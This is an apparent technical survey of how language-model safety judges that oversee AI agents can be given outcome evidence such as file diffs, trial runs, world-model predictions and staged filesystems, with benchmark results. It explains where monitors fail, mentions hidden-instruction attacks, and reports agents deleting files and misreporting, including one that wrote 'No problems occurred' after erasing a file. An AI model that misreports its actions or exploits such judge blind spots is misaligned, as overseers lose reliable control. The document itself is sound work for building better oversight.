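# Supplying simulated outcomes and environment state to language-model safety judges

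## What a safety judge is given to look at

A safety judge is a language model that reads evidence about what an AI agent did, or is about to do, and decides whether the action breaks a set of written safety rules. Companies use these judges because agents act too often for people to check every step. The verdict depends on both the model and the evidence designers give it. The text of an action often gives no hint of the harm, so designers have begun to add lists of changed files, results of trial runs and another model's forecast of the outcome.

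An agent is a language model that acts through tools such as a shell (a program that runs typed commands), a browser or an email account. The model writes a tool call, which is a structured request to run a command or send a message. A program called the harness carries out the request and returns the result to the model, which then writes its next call. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) describes sessions that repeat this loop hundreds of times.

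A run's trajectory is the record of its instructions, the agent's messages, the tool calls and whatever the tools returned. Environment state is the condition, at one moment, of the files, database rows, permissions, settings and screens that the agent can change. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, by the AI company Anthropic, gives the example of a flight-booking agent that says it has booked a flight, when what matters is whether the database holds a reservation. In practice, an agent's account can contradict the environment state. Zhong and colleagues collected 290 public reports of agents misusing files, and in one of them the agent wrote "No problems occurred" right after erasing a file. The agent carried on as if nothing had gone wrong in 68% of the reports that recorded its reaction to the harm. A judge that relies on the agent's own account will repeat such errors.

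### The judge as a function

It helps to write the judge down as a function:

$$v = J(a, h, R, e)$$

Here $a$ is the action, $h$ is the trajectory up to that point, $R$ is the set of safety rules, and $e$ is outcome evidence, meaning information about what the action changes in the environment. The verdict $v$ may be just "safe" or "unsafe", or it may include the broken rule and a short reason. Outcome evidence is optional, and many judges work without it. For example, *ToolSafe* (Mou, Xue and colleagues, 2026) defines judging before each step with the tools' specifications in place of $e$.

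How much the judge loses without $e$ depends on where the evidence of harm is. If an agent posts a password to a public website, the action and the history are probably enough. *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (You, Cai and colleagues, 2026) describes harder cases, in which the decisive fact is in a file or database record that was never logged, so the judge cannot recover it by reading the log carefully. *LatentRiskBench* (Cong, He and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark of such cases that pairs workflows ending in exactly the same action. In one example, an agent sends a marketing draft to an outside platform, which is routine unless internal pricing information got into the draft earlier in the workflow.

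Giving a judge more text does not always improve its decisions. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has a mode in which a judge approves or blocks actions in place of the user. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a version of the judge that reads only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. The designers removed the agent's prose so that the agent could not talk the judge into a bad decision, and they removed tool outputs because outsiders can plant hostile instructions there. When they put both back, the judge did worse on a test set of overeager actions. Yet by August 2026, Anthropic had started to supply selected facts about the environment, according to its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). The judge now receives the current status of the code repository before a command that could discard unsaved work, and the harness checks whether the destination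 is public or private before a code upload. These facts come from the system itself rather than from the agent's description of it.

Supplying such context can add little delay or expense. Cong and colleagues report that a judge that reads the history and environment records adds a median of 430 milliseconds and about $0.0028 per action, though the slowest 5% of checks took at least 1.9 seconds.

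Designers use the verdict in two ways. One is as a gate that stops an action before the harness executes it. In Claude Code, the agent looks for another route after a blocked call, and manual approval returns after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session. Such a gate is justified partly because people do the same job badly. In a study for Anthropic, 1,053 paid testers each saw one plainly dangerous command among routine approval prompts. They refused it 13.6% of the time, while the judge blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers may have been more careless than real owners because they were not working on their own projects.

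The other use is training. A designer can turn the verdict into a cost signal $c$, a number that penalises unsafe actions, and subtract it from the agent's reward for the task:

$$r = r_{\text{task}} - \lambda c$$

The weight $\lambda$ sets how much safety counts relative to completing the task. Verdicts can also serve as a positive score. In *Learning When to Act or Refuse*, Agarwal, Siyan and colleagues (2026) had a judge compare four complete trajectories for the same task in pairs, and rewarded each trajectory for the comparisons it won.

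A judge used as a gate needs its evidence before the action runs, but a judge used in training can wait until the run is over, because nobody depends on the environment where the agent practises. *Cordon* (2026), which proposes treating an agent's whole task as a transaction that can be rolled back, describes the same tension among existing safeguards: early checks can block an effect before it does damage, while later checks can inspect more real behaviour but may come too late to reverse the effect.

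### Four sources of outcome evidence

In a constructed example, a small company's file server is nearly full, and an employee tells an agent to free some disk space. The agent lists the largest folders, finds a 14-gigabyte folder named `tmp_export_old`, and proposes the command `rm -rf /srv/data/tmp_export_old`, which deletes the folder and everything in it without asking for confirmation. The folder holds last year's invoices, and no other copy exists. One of the safety rules forbids permanently deleting business records that have no backup.

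A judge with no outcome evidence sees a request for space, a list of folder names and sizes, and a command that deletes something that looks temporary. There is nothing about invoices in any of this. A cautious judge might block the command anyway, but it would have to block many harmless clean-ups on the same grounds.

Zhong and colleagues analysed the impact of 207 incidents and demonstrated attacks. Deletion accounted for 39% of the operations, and 40% of the cases with a known recovery status were unrecoverable. One agent tried to delete a file named "~" and wiped the user's home directory instead, because the shell reads "~" as shorthand for that directory. The study also found that filters that match the text of a command are a weak defence, since many different commands can delete a file and the same command can have very different effects depending on where it runs.

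Four sources can fill the gap. They differ in when they are ready and in how much of the evidence is real.

| Source | When it is ready | State before the action | State after the action | Main demand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observed state | After execution | Real | Observed | A record of the state before and after |
| Trial run | Before execution takes lasting effect | Real, in a copy | Observed in the copy | A faithful copy, cut off from the outside world |
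| World model's prediction | Before execution | Real, as far as the model's input describes it | Predicted | Extra model calls for each action |
| Emulated environment | During an invented run | Invented | Invented | A model that keeps its invented world consistent |

**Observed state.** If the harness saves a snapshot, a copy of the state, before and after the command, the judge can read the diff, a list of the differences. Here, the diff shows that 4,212 files are gone, with names starting at `INV-2025-0001.pdf`, and that free space has grown by 14 gigabytes. This is strong evidence, but the rule also depends on whether another copy exists, which a diff of the folder can't establish, so the designers would have to add the backup catalogue. *SABER* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, records such changes because safe and unsafe tool calls can look equally plausible. In one example, a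 tool for relocating files makes a limited move, while a tool for reclaiming space deletes a shared cache folder. For a gate, observed state arrives too late unless someone can restore the snapshot. For training or a later audit, it is usually the natural choice.

**A trial run** produces the same list of missing invoices without removing the real ones from the server. The harness runs the command in a separate copy of the environment, and the judge reads what happened there. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) describes a close variant called CAPER. It takes a snapshot of the container (the isolated set of files and processes in which the agent works), then runs the command in the container itself and holds back the output. If the approver allows the command, the changes stay. If not, the system discards the altered container and starts a new one from the snapshot.

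The trial run can mislead the judge if the copy is incomplete. If an engineer had left `/srv/data` out of the copy to save space, the trial would show almost nothing being deleted, and the judge would approve the deletion with more confidence than before. Restoring a snapshot also cannot undo effects outside the copy, such as a sent email. SABER prevents these effects by cutting the agent's container off from the network, so such a trial cannot reproduce what an outside service would have done.

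**A world model's prediction** describes how the environment will change if an action is taken, and producing it doesn't require a copy of the environment. In current systems for agents, the world model is usually a language model with suitable instructions. *SafePred* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2026) gives its world model the current screen, the candidate action, the task, the safety rules, the last few steps and the agent's plan. The world model returns a description of the immediate change and longer-term effects, along with the rules that the action would break. A fixed formula turns the broken rules into a risk score, and the agent must reconsider if every candidate action scores above a threshold.

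For the file server, the judge might read: "The folder will be permanently removed. Its name suggests an old temporary export. Low risk." Or it might read that the folder could contain business records and that the agent should look inside first. Both are guesses, because the world model has no information about the folder's contents beyond its name. It can, however, add general knowledge of how systems behave. Chen and colleagues describe an agent that changes the Python version in a computer's base environment to get a project running. The change looks like a harmless upgrade but later breaks services that depend on the old version, which a model can predict from knowing how such computers work. Predictions also become less reliable as the horizon, the number of actions ahead that they cover, gets longer.

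Using the prediction as a gate considerably increases the number of tokens (word fragments) that a model reads and writes. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*, compared agents working under such a gate with agents working without predictions. With the gate, average token use was 6.31 times as high in digital office tasks and 3.15 times as high in simulated household tasks. Those totals include both the predictions and the agent's repeated attempts after a block.

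**A fully emulated environment** replaces the server with an emulator, a language model that writes the tools' responses throughout the run. The ToolEmu framework introduced this approach in 2023, and later work such as *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself* (2025) builds on it. When the agent asks for the largest folders, the emulator writes a list. If the agent then deletes `tmp_export_old`, the emulator writes a confirmation, and some steps later it may produce a message from an accountant who cannot find the invoices. The judge reads the whole trajectory, including any simulated harm.

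This kind of evidence can indicate whether the agent tends to delete folders without looking inside them, but it contains no information about what is on the company's server, so it suits testing and training better than a live gate. The emulator may also be designed to favour harmful outcomes. *SafeAgent* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2025), whose examples include the vague request to "clean up the system", gives its simulator the harmful outcome to be studied along with the user's instruction and the history. This finds failures efficiently but is a poor way to estimate how often they occur.

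Keeping the simulated environment consistent is hard. After the deletion, the folder must disappear from later listings, free space must grow by the right amount, and a search for invoices must return nothing. *EnvSimBench* (2026), a test of language models as simulators, found them almost perfect on actions that change nothing and very poor when several parts of the state must change together. Deletions change several parts of the state, as do most actions that a safety judge might flag.

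### Counting right and wrong verdicts

Researchers test whether any of this evidence helps by comparing the judge's verdicts with the correct labels. Recall is the share of harmful actions that the judge flags. The false-alarm rate is the share of harmless actions that it flags. Precision is the share of flagged actions that are harmful, and it affects how long people keep taking the warnings seriously.

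Anthropic's published figures for its first Claude Code judge provide a realistic example. The judge missed 17% of a set of real overeager actions (a recall of 83%) and wrongly blocked 0.4% of ordinary internal traffic. The miss rate comes from only 52 actions, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. Suppose the judge reviews 10,000 actions and 1% of them are harmful, a proportion assumed here for easy arithmetic.

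| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 83 | 17 | 100 |
| Harmless | 40 | 9,860 | 9,900 |
| Total | 123 | 9,877 | 10,000 |

Precision is 83 out of 123, or 67%. Overall accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are correct, is 99.4%, but a judge that never flags anything would score 99.0%, because it is right about all 9,900 harmless actions. If only one action in a thousand is harmful, the working judge catches about 8 of 10 harmful actions, raises 40 false alarms and scores 99.6%, while the judge that never flags anything scores 99.9%. With no change to the working judge, its precision falls to about 17%.

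For the same reason, accuracy can hide the value of better evidence. In the table above, if file diffs helped the judge catch ten more harmful actions, recall would rise from 83% to 93%, but accuracy would rise by only a tenth of a percentage point.

Zhao and colleagues found world models that missed a substantial share of the risky cases but still had fairly high accuracy, because most of the records were harmless. Mou and colleagues tested several judges on 1,220 agent steps, of which 352 were unsafe. Qwen3Guard, a model built to screen chat messages, caught 6 of the 352 (a recall of 1.7%). Its accuracy was 70.6%, slightly below the 71.1% a judge would get by passing every step. GPT-4o, a general-purpose model from OpenAI, caught all 352, but its accuracy of 55.7% implies that it also flagged about 540 of the 868 safe steps.

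## Testing whether a judge lacks the evidence it needs

Recall and the false-alarm rate measure how often a judge errs, but not why. A judge that approves the deletion of `tmp_export_old` may have had no way to know about the invoices, or may have read about them and approved the command anyway. A file diff or a trial run could fix the error if the judge didn't know about the invoices. If it did, the designer needs clearer rules, a better prompt or a stronger model, and paying for extra evidence would be a waste. It is worth finding out which problem is more common before building anything.

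### The paired test

The paired test gives the judge two cases that end in the same action, which is safe in one and a violation in the other because the state of the environment differs. On the file server, both cases could end with `rm -rf /srv/data/tmp_export_old`, but the backup catalogue lists a copy of the folder only in the safe case. A judge that reads only the command gets the same input both times, so it cannot tell the cases apart, however capable it is.

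The score is called paired discrimination:

$$\Delta = P(\text{flag} \mid \text{unsafe}) - P(\text{flag} \mid \text{safe})$$

A judge that separates every pair scores 1, and a judge that takes no notice of the difference scores 0.

Recall alone can be misleading here. In *trajectory-judge*, Mohammadi (2026) planted faults in the records of a simulated customer-support agent, such as a refund issued without the required eligibility check. Four of the six fault types left the agent's final reply unchanged. On those four, a judge that saw only the customer's request and the reply had a recall of 34% to 76%, but it flagged the faultless versions of the same runs just as often, so its discrimination between faulty and faultless runs was zero. A smaller judge model flagged 397 of the 400 runs, which gave it 99% recall and no ability to discriminate.

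To separate the two causes of error, a designer can measure $\Delta$ once with the evidence the judge normally receives and once with the deciding fact stated plainly. The shortfall from a perfect score then splits in two:

$$1 - \Delta_{\text{now}} = \underbrace{(\Delta_{\text{fact}} - \Delta_{\text{now}})}_{\text{evidence}} + \underbrace{(1 - \Delta_{\text{fact}})}_{\text{judgment}}$$

### LatentRiskBench

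Cong and colleagues built LatentRiskBench around such pairs. For each one, they wrote an office workflow that follows company rules, stopped just before the final action, and listed the facts that decide whether the action is allowed. They then edited the earlier steps so that one of those facts broke a rule, and left the final action alone. They kept a pair only if it met four conditions:

- The action looked harmless or ambiguous by itself.
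- No single earlier step exposed the violation.
- The violation was detectable from the state as a whole.
- The label stayed the same when they reworded or reordered the steps without changing the state.

The core set has 100 pairs, 25 for each of four mechanisms.

| Mechanism | Final action | Unsafe state | Safe twin | Violations flagged from the action alone | Violations flagged with the state |
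|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| State accumulation | Submit a review form to a marketing partner | The form combines customers' identities with their purchase histories | The form holds only aggregate statistics and approved fields | 2 of 25 | 24 of 25 |
| Destination dependence | Send an order notification | The recipient is not the verified customer | The recipient is the verified customer | 3 of 25 | 24 of 25 |
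| Authorization dependence | Publish a product promotion | The required approval is missing | The approval is in place | 1 of 25 | 23 of 25 |
| Goal-shift dependence | Save the storefront settings | The change affects a setting the user never mentioned | The change affects only the banner text the user asked for | 3 of 25 | 25 of 25 |

The action-only judge received the rules and the full action, including its arguments and visible content. The other judge also received the user's request, the earlier steps and records from the environment, such as approvals, destinations and data-sensitivity tags. It was prompted to reconstruct the facts relevant to the rules, using only what the inputs supported, before deciding. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge model, the detection rate was 0.09 (95% interval 0.05 to 0.16) for the action-only judge and 0.96 (0.90 to 0.98) for the other. Cong and colleagues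 call the difference of 0.87 the state-reconstruction gain. Both judges detected every violation in 24 control cases where the action alone revealed it, such as sending a confidential file to an outside address.

A judge could also reach 0.96 by flagging nearly everything, but the judge with the state correctly passed 94% of the safe twins. The action-only judge's 0.09 probably doesn't reflect detection, since that judge receives the same action in both twins and should flag the safe one about as often.

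The jump appeared with all five judge models that Cong and colleagues tried. The last column of the table is the share of violations flagged minus the share of safe twins flagged.

| Judge model | Detection, action only | Detection, with state | Gain | Safe twins passed | Paired discrimination, with state |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.13 | 0.93 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.83 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.09 | 0.96 | 0.87 | 0.94 | 0.90 |
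| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.12 | 0.97 | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.79 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.07 | 0.89 | 0.82 | 0.93 | 0.82 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.09 | 0.88 | 0.79 | 0.92 | 0.80 |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 caught the most violations, but it also flagged 18% of the safe twins, so its discrimination was the lowest. With only 100 pairs, differences of a few points between models mean little. These are all older models, and even a small one did well, which suggests that the cases are fairly easy once the judge has the relevant facts. Human labels broadly support the verdicts. Two annotators labelled 148 items without knowing the intended answers, and on the state-dependent ones the main judge caught 92% of the items they considered violations and passed 92% of those they considered safe.

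#### Why access to the history was not enough

Cong and colleagues also tested seven configurations of guardrails (checks that can block or correct an agent's actions). The figures below are the shares of violations that remained under each configuration, as measured by the judge that was given the environment state.

| Guardrail | What it relies on | Left in place: visible in the action | Left in place: state-dependent |
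|---|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Keyword | Suspicious words | 0.92 | 1.00 |
| Llama Guard 3 | A content-moderation model | 0.92 | 1.00 |
| StepRule | Rules applied to individual steps | 0.76 | 1.00 |
| TrajRule | Rules applied to the history | 0.50 | 0.92 |
| LLMJudge | A language model's view of the current action | 0.25 | 0.67 |
| GuardAgent | A model's reasoning over the history | 0.17 | 0.39 |

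TrajRule can read the earlier steps but still misses 92% of the state-dependent violations. This alone is weak evidence that access to the history is not enough, because TrajRule takes 31 milliseconds and costs less than $0.0001 per action, so it probably does little reasoning about what it reads. Cong and colleagues also tried a judge that read the whole history without first reconstructing the relevant state. They report that it did not close the gap either, but give no detection rate.

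Mohammadi's experiment isolates the effect of the instruction more cleanly, because the same model read the same complete record of steps under two different prompts. On faults that left the final reply unchanged, the model's discrimination score was 0.69 when it was instructed to judge only whether that reply was sound, and 1.00 when it was instructed to check each step. The faults were breaches of customer-support procedure rather than safety harms, but the result supports the same practical advice that a judge needs both the history and an instruction to work out the relevant facts from it.

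This kind of reasoning is slower and more expensive than a simple filter. GuardAgent took a median of 510 milliseconds and cost $0.0032 per action, somewhat more than the judge that reconstructs the state. Llama Guard 3 took 96 milliseconds and cost $0.0002, but missed every state-dependent violation. Cong and colleagues suggest checking actions with outside effects before they run, and checking lower-risk internal actions later or by sampling.

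#### The company audit, and how typical the gain is

The idea for the benchmark came from a real marketing agent at an e-commerce company. Cong and colleagues audited four weeks of its work. The agent looked fine by the usual measures, completing 92% of its tasks with only 8% of outcomes breaking a rule. But the residual risk, the share of risky workflows in which the final action would still break a rule given the accumulated state, was 0.61. Outcome figures miss risks that have not yet caused harm, such as the marketing draft with internal pricing before the agent sends it. The researchers counted a violation only if a replay in an isolated sandbox also produced one. The judge wrongly flagged 2.5% of the harmless cases. The audit was done afterward, so it doesn't show how the agent would have behaved if the judge had been blocking its actions.

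Reconstructing the state raised the detection rate by 0.49 in the audit, compared with 0.87 on the benchmark. The benchmark figure is best read as a high-end estimate, because the benchmark excludes every pair in which the action alone revealed the violation. Even 0.49 may be high for ordinary agents, since it comes from the workflow that inspired the benchmark.

Other benchmarks contain few such cases. Cong and colleagues sorted the risky items in seven earlier agent-safety benchmarks by where the evidence of harm was. Their counts add up to 73 of 5,036 items (1.4%) that required the judge to reconstruct the state. Those benchmarks are not a sample of real work either, and many of their items center on hostile instructions planted in a tool's output. A designer has to look at their own agent's actions to find out how much a judge would benefit from better evidence.

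### Errors that more evidence would not fix

Judges also make mistakes when they can see the deciding fact. *SameFact* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses 300 pairs of cases that have the same tool call and differ in only one fact, which the judge is shown. Six models blocked between 53% and 74% of the unsafe actions and at most 2% of the safe ones. Missing evidence can't explain why they failed to block the other 26% to 47% of unsafe actions.

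The judges' success depended heavily on the type of fact. When the fact was an explicit rule that allowed or prohibited the action, discrimination was between 0.84 and 0.95. When it concerned the scope of someone's consent, such as data approved for internal analysis only, discrimination was between 0.31 and 0.47. Some of the misses may reflect debatable labels, because two reviewers who checked 120 pairs agreed in only 107 of them that the unsafe fact clearly implied a violation. These judges had to answer with a one-line verdict, while the LatentRiskBench judge had to set out the relevant facts. That may explain part of the difference between their results, though the cases and models differ too.

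Comparisons with human labels show both kinds of error. *OpenAgentSafety* (Vijayvargiya, Soni et al., 2025) gave agents real tools in isolated containers and used GPT-4.1 to judge the trajectories. Two experts labelled 100 runs by a GPT-4o agent. They rated 71.7% of the runs unsafe, while GPT-4.1 rated 35.9% unsafe.

Much of the harm GPT-4.1 missed was implied. An agent might call the tools that carried out an unsafe request without ever saying that it agreed to it. The instruction in the judge's prompt not to speculate beyond what was visible may have made this worse. GPT-4.1 also treated login problems and tool errors as signs that the agent had never reached the dangerous part of the task. It put 42.4% of runs in that category, compared with 20.7% for the experts. In these cases, the trajectory contained enough evidence for the judge to recognize the harm, though a file diff might have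 made it more obvious.

In other runs the judge probably did lack evidence. Vijayvargiya and colleagues wrote scripts that inspect the final files, databases and websites. In 6% to 15% of the runs that reached a risky point, depending on the agent, the scripts found harm but the judge had called the run safe. These runs often involved credentials. The scripts missed failed attempts, which leave no trace in the final state. For the GPT-4o agent, the scripts found harm in 33% of the runs that reached a risky point, while the judge found unsafe behaviour in 66%.

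A newer judge, GPT-5.6 Sol in *BARC-Bench* (2026), came much closer to human opinion. It read the trajectory, the final environment state and a list of task-specific unsafe actions. Across 300 runs, it agreed with the majority of three human reviewers 90.0% of the time, and the reviewers agreed with one another 93.3% of the time. It isn't clear how much of the improvement came from seeing the environment state, since the model and the instructions were also better. The reviewers also saw the judge's verdicts, which may have made them more likely to agree with it.

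### Deciding what counts as harm

A paired test needs correct labels, and these depend on whether "harmful" means that the agent agreed to something, tried it or did it. *SafeClawBench* (Tian, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) measured harm in three ways on 600 attacks, such as hostile instructions hidden in a document. Each attack was run on five agent models with no added defence, so each measure covered 3,000 cases.

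| Measure | What counts | Cases | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic | A judge finds that the agent's answer goes along with the attack | 840 | 28.0% |
| Audit evidence | The same answer also contains concrete evidence, such as a leaked secret or a commitment to an unsafe action | 504 | 16.8% |
| Sandbox | In a separate run with working tools, the agent makes a harmful change to the state | 124 | 4.1% |

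The agents rank differently depending on the measure. Qwen3.6-Plus had the second-highest rate of semantic failures (35.5%) but the second-lowest rate of sandbox harm (1.7%).

Of the 347 sandbox harms, 291 occurred in cases that had passed the semantic check. These totals cover four conditions, three with different defensive instructions and one with none. Tian and colleagues warn against reading the 291 as mistakes by the judge, because the semantic and sandbox results come from separate runs in which the agent may have behaved differently. Still, the semantic verdict was almost no help in predicting sandbox harm, which followed 3.05% of the failures and 2.86% of the passes. A verdict on what an agent says it will do is therefore a poor substitute for evidence of what it does with working tools.

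### Running the test on one's own judge

1. **Define a violation.** Decide whether an unsuccessful attempt counts, or only a real change to the environment.
2. **Collect risky actions.** Take them from the agent's logs and from incident reports, and count how many reveal their harm without any further context. The remaining share indicates how much the judge could gain from better evidence.
3. **Write the twins.** For each remaining action, identify the fact that makes it safe or unsafe and write a second case in which only that fact differs. Keep the final action identical, character for character.
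4. **Check the labels.** Ask two people to label every case with all the facts available and without seeing the intended answer. Drop the cases they disagree on.
5. **Run the judge four times on each case.** Give it the action alone, then its usual evidence, then the usual evidence with an instruction to list the relevant facts first, and finally the usual evidence with the deciding fact stated plainly. Use true facts, since a world model's prediction would add errors of its own.
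6. **Compare the values of $\Delta$.** With the action alone, the score should be near zero. If it isn't, the twins differ in some way the designer did not intend. If listing the facts closes most of the gap, the evidence was already there and a new prompt may be enough. If only the plainly stated fact helps, the designer should supply that kind of fact routinely or let the judge look it up. If the score stays low even then, the problem is the rules or the model.

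About 100 pairs are enough to reveal a large gap, but too few to approve a judge for heavy traffic. As Mohammadi points out, a judge with no false alarms in 100 clean runs could still have a false-alarm rate as high as 3.6%. At that rate, if 5% of runs were faulty, almost half of the judge's warnings could be wrong.

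## Capturing real effects with snapshots, file diffs and trial runs

If a paired test shows that the judge is missing facts about the environment, the most dependable remedy is to record what the action actually does. The harness can do this on the live system or in a copy, using much the same steps.

A written description of the expected change is a poor substitute for a record of the real one. *STAGE-Claw* (2026), a benchmark for agents, has a variant that replaces real updates with text describing the expected ones. Both models tested scored higher in that variant because the text left out invalid writes, missing files and side effects. The scores measure task completion rather than safety, but a judge that reads such text would miss the same failures.

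### From two snapshots to a page of evidence

The harness first needs an area to monitor, such as a folder or a set of database tables. It saves a snapshot of that area, runs the action, waits for any background processes to finish, and saves a second snapshot. A useful snapshot of files records each file's path, size, owner, permissions and hash (a short fingerprint computed from the contents).

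A program then compares the two snapshots. Pysklo, Zhuravel and Watson (2026), in *Agent-Diff*, do this for copies of office services such as Slack and Google Calendar, whose state they store in database tables. Every row has a key, an identifier that no other row in the table shares. Write $T_0$ and $T_1$ for a table before and after the run, and $K_0$ and $K_1$ for the keys in each. In slightly adapted notation, the diff has three parts:

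$$
\begin{aligned}
\Delta_{\text{add}} &= \{x \in T_1 : \text{key}(x) \notin K_0\} \\
\Delta_{\text{del}} &= \{x \in T_0 : \text{key}(x) \notin K_1\} \\
\Delta_{\text{mod}} &= \{(x, x') : x \in T_0,\ x' \in T_1,\ \text{key}(x) = \text{key}(x'),\ x \neq x'\}
\end{aligned}
$$

The same definitions work for files if the path is the key. A renamed file then looks like one deletion and one addition, unless the program also matches files by hash.

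Most raw diffs contain noise. Pysklo and colleagues list the fields to ignore, such as last-update times, and treat any other change the task does not call for as a side effect. Web traffic can be mostly noise. *ClawBench* (2026), which tests agents on live websites, logged 177,687 requests of the types that normally change something on a server, not counting the final request that would complete a task. Tracking and advertising made up 57.1% of them, and another 41.5% were automated security checks and queries that only read data.

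Filters can also remove the evidence of harm. Zhong and colleagues give the example of a script that adds an attacker's key to the user's login settings and deletes the system's audit log. A filter that skips all log files would hide the deletion. Ignoring particular fields is safer than ignoring whole folders, and telling the judge how many changes the filter removed also makes filtering safer.

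Next, the harness attaches information missing from the diff: the tool's output, the agent's permissions and any other record that the safety rules refer to. *Claw-Eval* (Ye, Liu and colleagues, 2026) collects three records of each run outside the agent's view: the agent's actions, the logs kept by the services it used, and a snapshot of the final environment. A plain language-model judge missed 44% of the safety violations that the full pipeline found. The pipeline also applies fixed rules about forbidden actions, so this difference can't be attributed to the snapshots alone.

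The result has to fit within the judge's input. Bui (2026) estimates in *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* that tool outputs take up 70% to 80% of an agent's context in a typical session. Bui's coding agent, OpenDev, saves long outputs to a file and passes on a short preview with a reference to that file. A preview of a diff should probably group changes by folder and put deletions and permission changes first, since showing only the first few lines could miss a harmful change later on. A judge with tools could open the full list of changes.

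For the disk-space example, the judge might receive this:

```
ACTION       rm -rf /srv/data/tmp_export_old
RUN IN       copy of /srv/data made at 09:14:05, network off
OUTPUT       none (exit code 0: success)
DELETED      4,212 files, 14.0 GB, all PDF
             INV-2025-0001.pdf ... INV-2025-4212.pdf
ADDED        0 files
MODIFIED     0 files
PERMISSIONS  agent may delete anything in /srv/data
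BACKUPS      catalogue lists no copy of this folder
IGNORED      3 changes to last-access times
NOT WATCHED  other folders, databases, email, remote services
FULL LIST    /evidence/0031/diff.txt
```

`rm` prints nothing when it succeeds, so the tool's output is useless here. The file names and the backup entry together establish the violation. The "not watched" line matters most when a diff is empty, because without it a judge could conclude that no harm occurred in places that weren't monitored.

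### Carrying out a trial run

A trial run applies this procedure to an isolated copy of the environment. The harness has to run the proposed command there with the same user account, working folder and settings it would have in the real environment.

Copying files is straightforward, but many agents work mainly through remote services, some of which can also be duplicated. *VeriEvolve* (2026) runs agents in cloned PostgreSQL databases, duplicated Notion workspaces and isolated GitHub repositories. However, the database snapshots do not fully represent some object types and some large tables, and Notion's linked views can distort the recorded state.

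Another option is to build a replica. Pysklo and colleagues treat a service as a function $f$ that takes a request $r$ and a state $S$ and returns a new state and an output. Their replica $\hat f$ has to match the real service only on the set $R^*$ of requests that their benchmark uses:

$$f(r, S) = \hat f(r, S) \quad \text{for every } r \in R^* \text{ and every } S$$

The benchmark covers 108 types of request across four services. The replicas leave out notifications because the agent being tested never sees them. This could be a serious omission for a safety judge, because a diff may show one cancelled calendar event but not the cancellation emails that fifty people would receive.

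*ClawBench* lets the agent use the real website instead of a copy and intercepts the request that would complete the task. In 153 human demonstrations, the interceptor caught every such request that the person reached and blocked nothing else. People had to mark the final request for each task in advance, which is rarely possible when an agent's work is open-ended.

### Staging changes until someone approves them

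After a trial run, the harness normally discards the copy and, if the judge approves, runs the command again on the real system. With staging, the system keeps the agent's changes separate from the live files until someone approves them, then applies those same changes.

Zhong and colleagues built a filesystem called YoloFS that does this for every file an agent can reach. To the agent, it looks like an ordinary disk. When the agent opens an existing file for writing, YoloFS copies the file into a separate store and sends the writes there. When the agent deletes a file, YoloFS marks the path as absent and leaves the real file alone. Renaming a file changes only the record of where its contents are, so even a very large file doesn't need to be copied.

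Each of these operations adds a journal entry that records what was at the path before. By default, YoloFS also puts a snapshot marker in the journal after every command. The entries between two markers are the change record for one command, and a program can compute the net changes from them without replaying the whole session. If the agent ran the deletion on the file server, the record would contain an entry for each of the 4,212 invoices.

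The agent can return to any snapshot. YoloFS adds another marker and rebuilds the earlier view, but keeps the abandoned entries in its journal. A judge can therefore see harmful actions that the agent later undid, which the final state alone would not show. The journal also records file accesses that the user or a rule blocked, which a comparison of two snapshots would miss. Only the user can commit the staged changes to the real files or discard them.

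Zhong and colleagues tested YoloFS on 11 tasks in which a routine command had a hidden destructive effect, such as a code-checking tool that deleted source files. Claude Code let the damage happen in 10 of the tasks when it ran without YoloFS. With YoloFS, the real files survived in all 11, and the agent reversed the damage itself in 8 after seeing the list of changes. It saw the changes in the other three but accepted them. In one of these, a deployment script copied the source code to a new folder and deleted the original, which the agent took to be normal for a deployment. A judge given the same diff could make the same mistake. The test projects had only 10 to 41 lines of code, so the lists of changes were much shorter than those from a real software build.

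Staging had little effect on ordinary work. On 112 routine file tasks, Claude Code succeeded 99% of the time with YoloFS and 98% without it, and the user had to step in an average of 0.4 times per task with YoloFS, down from 0.9. Read and write speeds stayed within about 2% of the underlying filesystem's. In a test based on real changes to the Linux kernel, committing more than 100,000 files took an extra 3.5 seconds.

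### Shadow repositories and transactional workspaces

YoloFS needs its own component in the Linux kernel. Two other designs use more familiar parts, but they watch less.

OpenDev logs changes made with the agent's own file tools and can undo the last 50. Bui points out that this log misses the effects of shell commands, such as a package installation that rewrites a project file. OpenDev therefore also saves a snapshot of the project folder in a separate, hidden Git repository after each step that changes files. Comparing two snapshots gives the diff. The agent still works directly on the live files, so the snapshots help detect and repair damage after it happens. A scheduled clean-up can discard unreferenced snapshots after seven days, so anyone who wants them for a later audit must save them sooner.

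Aegis OS, which Zhao (2026) describes as a transactional workspace, is closer to staging. It clones the project folder at the start of a session and keeps a second copy as a baseline. The agent works in the clone, and the system compares it with the baseline to find the changes. On some filesystems the clone is copy-on-write, meaning it shares the original's data on disk until one of them changes.

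| | OpenDev shadow repository | Aegis OS | YoloFS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where changes land first | Live files | A clone of the project | A separate store |
| Files covered | The project folder, except files that Git ignores | The project folder, except `.git` and bulky build folders | Every file the agent can reach |
| Cost | Grows with the number of files and the size of changed ones | 6 to 35 milliseconds to clone 1,000 files (78 MB) | Read and write speeds within about 2% of normal |

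The time for Aegis OS depends on the disk format. Zhao measured 6.3 milliseconds on a Mac, 15.6 on Linux with a format that supports copy-on-write, and 35.1 on Linux with one that doesn't. In the middle case, the ordinary copy command was faster, at 9.9 milliseconds. The designs would differ much more on the file server. A shadow repository would have to read and store 14 gigabytes of invoices to protect them from deletion, whereas a copy-on-write clone would take almost no extra space.

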